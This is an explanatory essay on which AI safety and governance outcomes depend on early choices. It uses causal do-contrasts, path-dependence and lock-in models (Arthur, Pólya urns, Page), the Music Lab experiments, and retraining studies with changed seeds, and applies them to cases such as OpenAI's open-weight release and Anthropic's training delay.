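# Which AI safety and governance outcomes depend on early choices, and how to test that dependence

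## What it means for an outcome to depend on an early choice

Some features of how artificial intelligence (AI) turns out depend on early choices, such as which government writes a rule first or what data a company trains a model on first. Others would arrive under almost any set of choices, because competition, physics or independent discovery leads to them. People who study AI's risks disagree about how much any one decision matters. Telling the two kinds of features apart is a problem of cause and effect. It bears on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and on AI governance, the laws, standards and company rules that apply to AI.

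An early choice is a decision that someone takes while several long-run outcomes are still possible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) claims that decisions about architecture, data and the openness of models leave "foundational imprints", or durable traces in later models. The paper supports this claim with examples, but examples alone cannot establish whether it is true.

In July 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was about a week from publishing an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers that training sets inside it, and anyone who holds them can run and alter the model without asking its maker. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then postponed the launch for more safety tests and gave no new date, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). The release came on August 5, as reported by Goldman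 (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, roughly three weeks behind plan. On the question of whether the public would get OpenAI's weights, the postponement had only a delay effect: it changed when the outcome arrived but not whether it arrived. (The extra tests may also have changed the model. That would be a different outcome.)

The release was a different kind of decision because OpenAI could not reverse it. Altman had written that the weights "can't be pulled back" (quoted in Gizmodo, 2025). OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that after release it could not add safeguards against a determined attacker or revoke that attacker's access. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that nobody can roll back every copy of an open model once people have downloaded the weights.

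The August decision permanently changed whether these particular weights are public, but it may have had only a small effect on what the public can do with open models. OpenAI concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models in general. It had deliberately trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b for harmful biology, and on most of its evaluations at least one existing open model came near to matching that copy. This is a developer's assessment of its own release, though OpenAI did publish the comparison. Any claim that an outcome depends on a choice therefore has to specify the outcome precisely enough to distinguish between effects like these.

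### Dependence as a contrast between two interventions

Call the choice that someone made A, and a realistic alternative B. The dependence of the outcome on the choice is then a difference between two probabilities:

P(outcome | do(choice A)) − P(outcome | do(choice B))

A value near 1 means that the outcome almost always follows A and almost never follows B. A value near 0 means that it is about equally likely after either, and a negative value means that A makes it less likely than B does. The expression isn't specific to AI. *The impact of teenage pregnancy on school dropout in Brazil* uses the same difference, under the name average causal effect, to study whether pregnancy leads girls to leave school.

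Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, describe a causal model as a set of equations, one for each variable, where each equation gives the process that normally fixes that variable's value. To work out do(X = x), the analyst replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. This represents setting the choice X directly, whatever would normally have led to it, and letting its effects follow as usual. The result is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the choice had been different and everything not caused by it had stayed the same.

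Ordinary conditional probability, written without the "do", gives the chance of an outcome when we observe a choice, rather than when we intervene to make it. Stained fingers predict lung cancer because smokers tend to have them, but scrubbing the stains off would not change anyone's risk. *Epidemiology, genetic epidemiology and Mendelian randomisation* gives this example. The probabilities with and without the "do" differ whenever some unmeasured or uncontrolled factor influences both the choice and the outcome, as *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains.

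A made-up case shows how far a simple comparison of countries can differ from the do-contrast. Suppose half of all countries have a strong technology regulator, and 80% of those pass an early AI law, against 20% of the rest. Suppose also that ten years later AI companies publish useful safety reports in 70% of the countries with strong regulators and 30% of the others, and that the law makes no difference. A simple comparison finds useful reports in 62% of the countries that passed the law (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) and 38% of those that did not (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3), so the law appears to work. If regulator strength is the only common cause of the law and the reports, the correct procedure is to take the rate within each kind of country, with and without the law, and average the rates according to how common each kind is. This gives 50% (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) in both cases, so the do-contrast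 is zero.

The correction works here because the example specifies the common cause. In real cases an analyst has to assume it, and Pearl and Bareinboim stress that nobody can deduce causal assumptions from non-experimental data. This is why a rerun, which repeats a process from the same start with one early step changed, is valuable evidence. A laboratory can rerun the training of a small model, but nobody can rerun the events of summer 2025.

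The contrast also depends on B, the alternative choice. OpenAI's release looks momentous if the alternative is a world in which no company ever publishes weights, but much less important if OpenAI keeps its weights private while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta go on publishing theirs. The second comparison is the useful one because OpenAI could have chosen that alternative. An outcome is contingent if it would probably not have happened under a realistic alternative choice, and convergent if it would have happened under most realistic alternatives, perhaps at another date. Where a choice comes in degrees, such as months of delay or dollars of funding, it also helps to estimate its leverage, which is how much the later outcome changes for a given change in the early choice.

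### At the time, in the long run, or only the date

People who say that a decision "mattered" may mean that it changed what happened soon afterwards, the eventual outcome, or how soon that outcome came about. People often treat evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

A process is path dependent when its end point depends on what happened along the way. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, argues that people usually conflate two kinds of path dependence. A process shows outcome dependence if past events change what happens in a given period, and equilibrium dependence if they change where the process settles in the long run. Page defines an equilibrium as a stable long-run distribution over outcomes, so a process that keeps fluctuating in a steady pattern also counts as settled.

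Page illustrates the difference between the two with elections in early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in office. Who held the seat each term depended entirely on who had held it the term before, yet over many terms each man held it about equally often, whoever went first. The settlement of the American West may have worked similarly. The regions that gained people in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years, but Page suspects that California would probably be the most populous state today even if nobody had found gold at Sutter's Mill.

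Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, since the long run consists of individual periods, but the reverse does not hold. Equilibrium dependence also requires at least two equilibria the process could settle into, which can happen when early success makes later success more likely. If there is only one, history can change the path but not the long-run outcome. Page notes that people who say history matters generally mean the long run, but can usually show only that a present event depended on an earlier one. The same problem can arise with AI. If a company holds back a model for a month, a rival may lead the field for that month, and this effect is easy to document. But the month's rankings are little evidence of whether the delay changes who leads in ten years.

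An early choice may also affect when an outcome happens. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, believes people cannot prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) but can slow its arrival, and proposes delaying it until 2040. In the terms above, the group treats the arrival of superintelligence as convergent and its timing as contingent.

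In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions). Its other research continues during the pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial in a field where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The AI Futures Project estimates a much smaller effect on AI as a whole. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the group's modelling, in which the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

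These two assessments are compatible. Six weeks could change which company gets somewhere first while hardly changing when anyone gets there.

Delaying one outcome can also change another. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, because safety work would have time to catch up. If so, when capable AI arrives helps determine whether it is safe. He has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) disputes how much time this would gain, without challenging his argument that more time would help. It uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day version that Anthropic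 has adopted by 37 days. The gain is modest because researchers continue to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures all come from one family of models with wide error bars, so they are rough estimates. They still make it clearer that the disagreement is about how long a delay must be before it changes other outcomes.

### How much of an outcome's duration is due to the choice

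The do-contrast gives the difference that a choice makes to the probability of an outcome. It is silent on how long the outcome lasts and on how much good or harm it does meanwhile. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, bring these together. Take some state of affairs, such as a law being in force. Let T be how long it lasts given the choice, and V the total value it contributes over that time. Let ΔT and ΔV be the differences that the choice makes to each, compared with the alternative. Then:

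- Significance: Sig = ΔV/ΔT, the average value per unit of time that the choice adds.
- Persistence: Per = T, how long the state of affairs lasts once it exists.
- Contingency: Con = ΔT/T, the share of that duration that is due to the choice.

Multiply the three and the T's and ΔT's cancel, which leaves ΔV, the value that the choice added.

A hypothetical law requires AI companies to report serious incidents and lasts 14 years. If its sponsors had not pushed it through, a similar law would have begun 3 years later and ended on the same date. So T = 14, ΔT = 3 and Con = 3/14, or about 0.21. If each year of reporting prevents 10 units of harm, the law prevents 140 units, and its sponsors can take credit for 30 of them (10 × 14 × 3/14).

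Now suppose that no law would have passed otherwise. ΔT becomes 14, Con becomes 1, and the sponsors get credit for all 140 units. The credit changes only because we have changed our assumption about what would have happened without the law. We can rarely be certain about that, so the framework has a version that replaces T and V with expected values. The table adds a case with a 60% chance that the later law would have passed and a 40% chance that none would have. It also adds a case where the later law would have ended late too.

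| What would have happened otherwise | Years of law otherwise | ΔT | Con | Harm prevented by acting early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law starts 3 years later, same end date | 11 | 3 | 0.21 | 30 |
| No law | 0 | 14 | 1 | 140 |
| 60% chance of the first case, 40% of the second | 6.6 (expected) | 7.4 | 0.53 | 74 |
| Law starts and ends 3 years later | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The framework works poorly for the last row. The law lasts equally long either way, so Con is zero, and acting early gains nothing if every year is worth the same. But suppose the first three years are unusually dangerous and reporting prevents 20 units a year during them. Acting early then prevents 170 units in total instead of 140, a gain of 30, but ΔT is still zero, so significance can't be calculated because it requires dividing by ΔT. MacAskill and his co-authors say that their definitions make most intuitive sense when a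 choice adds time. They sketch an alternative, Con′ = ΔV/V, which measures contingency by value instead of duration and gives 30/170, about 0.18, here. Con′ is harder to estimate because it requires knowing the value of the outcome with and without the choice.

When T is uncertain, Con is the expected number of years added divided by the expected duration. Suppose the law has an even chance of lasting 4 years or 24, and acting early adds 3 years in both cases. The expected duration is still 14 years, so Con is still 3/14, or 0.21. Averaging the ratios for the two cases, 3/4 and 3/24, gives 0.44, which overstates the gain when multiplied by the other two factors.

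*Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob, 2022) defines contingency the opposite way, as the percentage of the time that would have come anyway. For the first law in the table, that is 11/14, or 79%, which equals 1 − Con.

High persistence is easy to mistake for high contingency. OpenAI's published weights will persist for as long as anyone keeps a copy, but open models of similar ability would have existed even if OpenAI had not published them. Lock-in, a third concept, is an event after which uncertainty about some long-run feature of the future is much smaller than before. It does not imply contingency either, because the future can settle on an outcome that would have happened anyway.

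### The seven outcomes

Whether an outcome depends on an early choice varies by feature of AI, and seven features cover most of what people in safety and governance argue about.

1. Whether anyone builds highly capable AI at all, meaning systems that can take over AI research or nearly all office work.
2. When that happens. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. The assumption is itself about a choice.
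3. Who builds it. With US companies a few months apart and Chinese models rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, the order could change for small reasons.
4. What values models acquire, in the sense of what they steadily favour, avoid or refuse. Some Chinese models, for example, refuse politically sensitive requests in line with Chinese content rules.
5. Whether models' written reasoning stays readable. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can check those steps only if the text remains intelligible and reflects how the model reached its answer.
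6. Which safety laws exist. In the United States a proposed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would take over the framework of two state laws, SB 53 and RAISE, incident reporting included, and bar states from making their own rules, according to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*.
7. How power is distributed among companies, governments and everyone else once AI is very capable.

Whether an outcome depends on early choices affects where people should put their effort. If an outcome is truly convergent, work to prevent it can at most buy time, and preparing for it may be a better use of a career or a budget. If it is contingent, the best time to act is before it settles. Amodei maintains that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei asserts more than he argues that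 all will go well if everyone does their job. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* shows that the value of only bringing progress forward is extremely sensitive to whether doing so also brings forward the end of humanity. He suggests either resolving that question or working on "changing where we are going, rather than just how soon we get there". Changing only the date of an outcome can still be valuable. A campaigner who expects an incident-reporting law to come anyway can gain three years of reporting by getting it passed sooner, which may be worth a great deal if those are the dangerous years.

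## Models and repeated experiments on choices that reinforce themselves

An early choice is most likely to shape the long run if it makes the same choice more attractive to whoever decides next. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes an island where cars have just arrived and there is no rule about which side of the road to use. Drivers soon all keep to the same side, because the more people drive on one side, the more dangerous the other becomes. Which side they settle on may depend on a few drivers' reactions, or on a dog running into the road.

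Economists say an option has increasing returns when it becomes more valuable as more people choose it. Increasing returns are the usual explanation of how a small early difference could have a large and permanent effect. Researchers can test this explanation by running a model or a small experiment many times from the same start and checking whether it ends in the same place.

### Arthur's competing technologies

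In Arthur's model two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. People arrive one at a time as their old equipment wears out, choose whichever new technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half of them (type R) start out preferring A and half (type S) start out preferring B. The value of each technology also depends on how many people have already adopted it, written n_A and n_B:

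| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

The initial preferences mean that a_R is larger than b_R, and b_S is larger than a_S. The numbers r and s are the value that each earlier adopter adds. Only the order in which the two types arrive is left to chance. Arthur calls this a "historical small event", meaning an event that someone studying the market doesn't know about.

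Suppose that technology A is initially worth 10 to type R adopters and technology B is worth 5, that type S adopters have the opposite preference, and that each adopter of a technology adds 1 to its value. At first everyone follows their own preference, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one with equal probability. Once A leads by 6, it is worth more than B even to type S, so everyone chooses A from then on and the lead keeps growing. In general, type S switches to A when n_A − n_B is greater than (b_S − a_S)/s, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of adopters, a_S and b_S are the initial values of A and B to type S, and s is the value each adopter adds. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains that lock-in to one technology or the other is certain to happen eventually.

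In this example, the mathematics of random walks shows that the market locks in after 36 adopters on average and that each technology wins half the time. Until lock-in, replacing the next S adopter with an R adopter raises A's chance of winning by 1/6. The effect is the same for the second adopter as it would be for the two-hundredth, if the market were still open by then. After lock-in, a single adopter has no effect on which technology wins. Early adopters therefore matter more in this model only because the market is more likely to be open when they arrive.

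The winner need not be the better technology in the long run, because adopters consider only their own benefit at the time. The winner is also hard to displace. When A leads by 100, an S adopter gets 95 more from A than from B, so a government would have to pay that person more than 95 to choose B, and the subsidy needed rises with each further sale of A.

The result depends on increasing returns. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns because it becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. If both technologies have diminishing returns, people go back to one when the other gets far ahead, and the market shares end up the same whatever order people arrive in. Arthur calls such a process ergodic, meaning that small events average out.

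In Arthur's model, adopters can't switch later, and nobody owns either technology, so no company can cut its prices to win an early lead. Neither assumption fits commercial AI very well. A business that rents access to one company's model can often move to another's, which would weaken lock-in, but a developer could strengthen it by spending money to attract early customers. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) also finds that the tendency toward lock-in can be stronger when adopters act on expectations about what later adopters will choose.

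### One urn that reinforces and one that corrects

The Pólya urn is a simpler model of reinforcement. It starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each draw makes the drawn colour more likely next time. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

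After n draws the urn holds n + 2 balls. If k of them are red, drawing red next makes the red share (k + 1)/(n + 3), while drawing blue makes it k/(n + 3). These shares differ by 1/(n + 3), and so do the expected final shares, because in this urn the expected share at any later time equals the present share. With two red balls and one blue, for instance, the next red share is 3/4 with probability 2/3 and 1/2 with probability 1/3, which averages to the present share of 2/3. At the first draw n is 0, so drawing red instead of blue raises the expected final red share by 1/3. At the 98th draw n is 97, and the increase is 0.01.

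If the first draw is red, blue still has a one in four chance of ending up with the majority. Uncertainty shrinks gradually, with the first ten draws accounting for five sixths of the variance in the final share and the first 98 for 98%. In Arthur's market, by contrast, lock-in happens at one particular adopter's choice.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, describes another urn in which the person adds a ball of the opposite colour to the one drawn. If 60 of 100 balls are red, most draws are red, so most of the added balls are blue and the red share falls. The share always settles at one half. Page suggests that politics may sometimes work this way, when a success for people who favour market solutions rouses those who favour bureaucratic ones.

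The first draw has the same size of immediate effect in both urns: it leaves three balls, of which a third or two thirds are red, depending on the colour drawn. Once each urn holds 100 balls, the expected share of red after a red first draw differs from the expected share after a blue one by a third in the Pólya urn and by 0.0002 in the correcting urn. Each draw in the correcting urn depends on the draws before it, so the process has outcome dependence, but it has no equilibrium dependence. Measuring only how far the first draw moves the share therefore can't show whether the effect will last.

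### Page's objections

Many writers treat increasing returns and path dependence as the same thing. Page shows with two more urns that neither implies the other.

One of them starts with four balls: red, maroon, green and brown. Drawing red adds a maroon ball and drawing maroon adds a red one. Green and brown work the same way. Drawing any colour makes that colour less likely next time, so there are no increasing returns. But if red and maroon are counted as one colour, and green and brown as another, this is exactly the Pólya urn, and the two can end up in any proportion. A choice can therefore have lasting effects by making a different choice more likely, as when one institution creates conditions in which another does well.

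The other urn gives brown a head start over maroon. Drawing either colour makes it more likely next time, but a brown draw adds a batch of brown balls that gets larger each round. Brown always takes over in the end, so this urn has only one possible outcome despite its increasing returns. Arthur's model gives the same result if all adopters are of one type. The first adopter chooses the better technology, which makes it better still, and everyone else then chooses it too.

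Page gives the historical example of cars around 1900. Petrol, steam and electric cars all had increasing returns, but Page argues that petrol's were by far the largest, partly because "you cannot carry electricity in a can", and that petrol would win even if history were rerun a million times. This is a judgement, since nobody can rerun the car market, but the example shows a gap in many arguments about AI. Evidence that a technical standard becomes more useful as more developers adopt it is not enough to show that a different standard could have won.

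Page also objects to using the Pólya urn as the standard example of path dependence, because the order of past draws doesn't affect later ones. After three red draws and one blue, the urn holds four red balls and two blue ones whether the blue came first or last. Each possible order of those four draws also has the same probability, 1/20. Page calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path", because the set of past events matters but not their sequence. Historians usually mean more than this when they say that history matters.

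This is consistent with the finding that the first draw matters 33 times as much as the 98th, because an early draw changes the later ones. Forcing the first draw to be red tends to make more of the later draws red. In the finished record, though, that first ball looks like any other, and rearranging the record would not change the urn's contents. Similarly, a list of which countries adopted an AI rule, or which companies adopted a safety practice, may not show which adoption influenced the rest. In Arthur's model, by contrast, the order of arrival affects the outcome. With the numbers used above, six R adopters followed by six S adopters lock in A, while the same twelve people arriving alternately split the market evenly.

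Page uses the Ergodic Theorem as a demanding test of claims about the long run. A process has a single long-run distribution over outcomes, whatever happened early on, if it has a finite number of possible states, its rules never change, and it can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route. Anyone who claims that an early choice has a permanent effect therefore has to say which of these conditions fails. OpenAI's release of open weights fails the third, because nobody can undo it. It is harder to identify a failed condition for the claim that one AI company's lead will last. That would require showing that rivals could never catch up, or that the lead itself changes the rules of competition. Page adds that a process with very many states may take so long to settle that its long-run distribution is of no practical use. An early choice could then matter for as long as anyone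 cares about, even if all three conditions hold.

### Eight runs of the same music market

The Music Lab experiment ran the same music market eight times in parallel with real people. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 participants, mostly American teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group and the rest to eight "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs, while participants in each world could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs, no downloads and a similar audience.

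The researchers ran this design twice, both times with about 700 people in each world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random positions in a grid. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made other people's choices much more noticeable.

The team measured inequality with the Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares, which is 0 if all songs get equal shares and approaches 1 if one song gets nearly everything. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group, and inequality was greater in the second experiment. The team measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. Luck alone would produce some difference, especially as each world in the first experiment recorded only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. So they split the independent group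 in half at random 1,000 times and compared the halves. Songs' shares differed more between worlds than between halves, and this effect was also larger in the second experiment. The results for both measures were significant at the 1% level in the first experiment and the 0.1% level in the second.

The team measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group, and quality still affected success. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. Success was also more unequal in every world than in the independent group. Greater inequality was therefore a convergent outcome in this experiment, while the identity of many winners was contingent. An AI market could follow the same pattern, with concentration likely under most early choices but the leading company much less certain.

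The comparison between the two experiments is less reliable than the comparisons within them, because the team recruited from different parts of the same website and the share of women and girls rose from 36% to 74%. Salganik and colleagues do not think this difference in participants had a substantial effect. They also found that inequality and unpredictability were fairly stable as more people took part, so a larger audience would probably not have made the worlds converge.

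The worlds in Music Lab diverged by chance, whereas Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, changed an early step on purpose. In a similar market with 12,207 participants, they inverted the popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. The false ranking became self-fulfilling for most songs, but the very best songs recovered in the long run, and the market as a whole never fully adopted the inverted order. Still, popularity followed quality less closely than before, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

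*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how such a recovery can happen. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what is best instead. Their choices make the better option somewhat more popular, which gives others a reason to choose it, and it may eventually take the lead. This works only if people can judge quality for themselves, as anyone in the music experiments could by listening for a few minutes.

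### Relying on AI and losing skill

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person who does many similar tasks and gives some of them to an AI. The person's skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, and p is the share of tasks that they delegate. The AI's skill, θₐ, is fixed. The two quantities change together:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

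In the upper equation, the term with (1 − p) is what people learn by practising, and the term with Δ is the skill they lose by delegating. In the lower equation, people delegate more whenever the AI makes smaller errors than they do, and κ sets how quickly they adjust. The factors outside the square brackets keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

If the share of tasks a person delegates, p, never changes, their skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp) regardless of where it started. When Δ is 2, a person who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54.

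Once people adjust their reliance to results, there are two stable end states: full skill with no delegation, and full delegation with no skill. Suppose the AI's skill and the person's skill are both 0.5, and Δ is 2. Someone who starts by delegating slightly less than a third of their tasks reaches full skill, while someone who starts slightly above a third loses it all. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead, the threshold for the same person falls to a ninth or lower. A better AI makes delegation worthwhile for longer, so more people end up dependent on it.

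Small changes matter most for people near the dividing line. A week of extra practice could decide the long-run result for someone close to it but have no lasting effect on someone far from it. A person's early results may not show which side they are on, because someone who starts out less skilled than the AI can do better with it at first and worse later.

Huang and Vishnoi present this as a qualitative model and have not fitted it to data on real people. They also found two end states under many other assumptions, though dependent people keep some skill if they learn something from reading the AI's work. A more serious problem is that the model assumes practice eventually makes a person without AI perfect, so they overtake any imperfect AI. This assumption is doubtful for tasks at which AI already beats experts. On such tasks, a person might still want to keep a skill, but delegating would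 not necessarily make their work worse.

A school or employer could test the model's prediction that people who start on opposite sides of the dividing line will diverge. By sometimes setting people tasks without AI, it could track their skill and reliance and estimate where the line lies.

### Beliefs that come back as evidence

Chatbots influence what people believe, and companies train chatbots on what people write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this loop could entrench false beliefs across a whole population. They support the argument with a mathematical model, a simulation and data on real conversations.

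In the mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI all try to estimate the same number. Each person makes noisy measurements, which would lead them to the right answer if they relied on nothing else. But the AI learns from the people, and they treat its estimate as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns from the result, and the error can grow. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Everyone reaches the truth with probability 1 if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is greater. The team ran the model 15 times with (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ at 1.1, and every run converged on a false value.

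With 100 people, two weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. But trust in each individual tends to fall as a group grows, as they acknowledge in a footnote, so the condition may be harder to meet than this example suggests. If an AI with a million users gives each of them a millionth of a full weight, (N − 1)λ₁ is about 1, and the threshold is crossed only if people trust the AI more than themselves. The danger therefore depends on quantities that nobody has measured for real chatbots.

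For the simulation, the team had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions on a political or social question. Another copy played an authority that collected their views and sent back a summary. Over 200 rounds, the opinions gathered near one end of the scale on all four questions the team tried, and eight runs showed the same general pattern. The researchers had told the agents how much to trust the authority, so the simulation shows what could happen given that trust. The loss of diversity also doesn't by itself show path dependence, because if every rerun of a question ended at the same extreme, the early opinions would have had no effect on the result.

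The real data came from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. The team identified concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages and measured how varied they were. The variety declined over the year among GPT-4 users but increased among GPT-3.5 users. The team then looked for sudden changes in the trend when a new version of a model replaced an old one. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates they could study, although other measures gave mixed results for one of the dates. When the team followed heavy users individually, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

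These results are some evidence that updates to a chatbot can narrow what people write to it. They don't establish that the loop between training data and users is the cause, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A year of data also can't show whether a narrowing is permanent. The researchers suggest that AI companies run randomised trials, which would provide much stronger evidence because the companies could give different users different versions at the same time.

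### Whether a society of AI agents keeps its first norms

Researchers can also run the same society many times if its members are language models. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave groups of AI agents a shared lake to fish. The agents must catch enough to avoid starving without using up the fish. In each round they decide how hard to fish, may pay to punish one another, learn how others are doing, and vote on a rule for the group.

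The early choice was the norm that each agent started with. Altruistic agents began with statements such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and selfish ones with statements such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Gupta and colleagues tested altruistic, selfish and mixed groups, using seven language models, in a rich lake where fish bred quickly and a harsh one where they bred slowly. They ran each combination ten times, for at most 50 rounds per run. The table shows how much of the variation in how long societies lasted was accounted for by each factor.

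| Factor | Rich lake | Harsh lake |
|---|---|---|
| Which language model | 28% | 6% |
| Starting norms | 2% | 2% (not significant) |
| Effect of norms differing by model | 4% (not significant) | 11% |

In the rich lake, societies of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 agents usually lasted about 30 rounds whatever their starting norm. DeepSeek-R1 societies often reached the 50-round limit, especially when they began selfish. In the harsh lake, societies of these larger models lasted longer if they began altruistic, while societies of smaller models collapsed early with either norm. The effect of the starting norm therefore ranged from none to large, depending on the lake and the model.

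The model is also an early choice for anyone setting up groups of AI agents, and in the rich lake it mattered far more than the instructions. The rules for making decisions also had a large effect. In further runs with three of the models, societies that could vote on a rule but not learn from one another's success lasted 27.1 rounds on average. Those that could learn but not vote lasted 17.6 rounds, and those that could do neither lasted 16.2.

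Ten runs per combination is a small sample, and runs that stop after 50 rounds can't show differences that would have appeared later. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently to the norms they are given. Unlike people, agents built on the same model share most of their habits from the start, which may partly explain why a sentence or two of instruction changed so little.

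### From small worlds to real institutions

A small experiment can establish that a mechanism is strong enough to produce an effect. Music Lab showed that seeing other people's choices is enough to make markets with the same songs and audience diverge, but it could not show how large the effect is elsewhere. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be far stronger in real cultural markets, where advertising, reviews and media attention all contribute, and they suspect that offering only 48 songs further weakened it in the experiment.

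Urn models also have fixed rules, whereas people in real institutions can see where a process is heading and change its rules. For example, a legislature can ban a bad technical standard that is spreading. Such changes can undo an early choice, but they can also make it permanent if the people who benefit from it write the next set of rules.

How easily people can judge quality may be the most useful thing to check before applying these results to AI governance. The best songs recovered from a false ranking because listeners could hear that they were good. A government deciding whether to copy another country's AI law can't judge its quality so directly. If the law is meant to prevent rare disasters, years may pass without evidence of whether it works. A poor law that became popular early could therefore stay popular longer than a poor song would, unless governments find a way to test such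 laws sooner.

The number of reruns also limits what anyone can conclude. If a process ends the same way in all eight runs, the chance of a different ending on the next run could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. Ten identical runs lower that limit to 26%, and fifty lower it to 6%. With a single run, which is all we have of history, the limit is 95%.

People living through that single run can easily overlook this. Salganik and colleagues point out that the more listeners know about each other's choices, the more they seem to agree, so success looks predictable in retrospect. Participants in one Music Lab world could see which songs others in that world seemed to like, but could not find out that another world preferred different ones.

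## Retraining AI models with one early step changed

Researchers can train the same language model twice and change one early step the second time. Because they set that step themselves, the difference between the two finished models directly estimates the causal effect of changing it. These experiments therefore provide the strongest causal evidence about early choices in AI.

Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Many developers end pretraining with a shorter phase of higher-quality text, called midtraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Preference optimisation uses comparisons between answers to make the preferred kind more likely. Developers call the last two stages post-training.

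A typical experiment changes something in one stage of training, keeps the later stages identical and compares how the finished models behave. But two models can turn out differently even without a deliberate change, so it helps to know first how large those differences are.

### Differences due to chance

A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of a training run, mainly the order of the training batches and the starting values of the model's parameters (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025).

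Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size differed only in their seeds. They measured how much the runs' predictions differed during training by summing p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models give each token. The sum is zero when the predictions are identical. It is 0.51 when the first model gives "yes" and "no" 50% each and the second gives them 90% and 10%.

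For about the first 16 steps, every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability. By step 256 the models had learned how common each word is, which made their predictions more similar. Between then and about step 2,000 they began to use context, but in different ways, so their predictions diverged even as all of them got better at prediction. After that the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest never did.

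In Page's terms, the seed produced outcome dependence at every size but less equilibrium dependence in the larger models. This doesn't show that large models all end up the same, because the larger models here had only 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Results also varied a lot around the average, and predictions of rare words ended up further apart than they had been at the start of training. Fehlauer and colleagues did not look at refusals or values, and a model's answers to unusual requests may well behave more like its predictions of rare words than its predictions of common ones.

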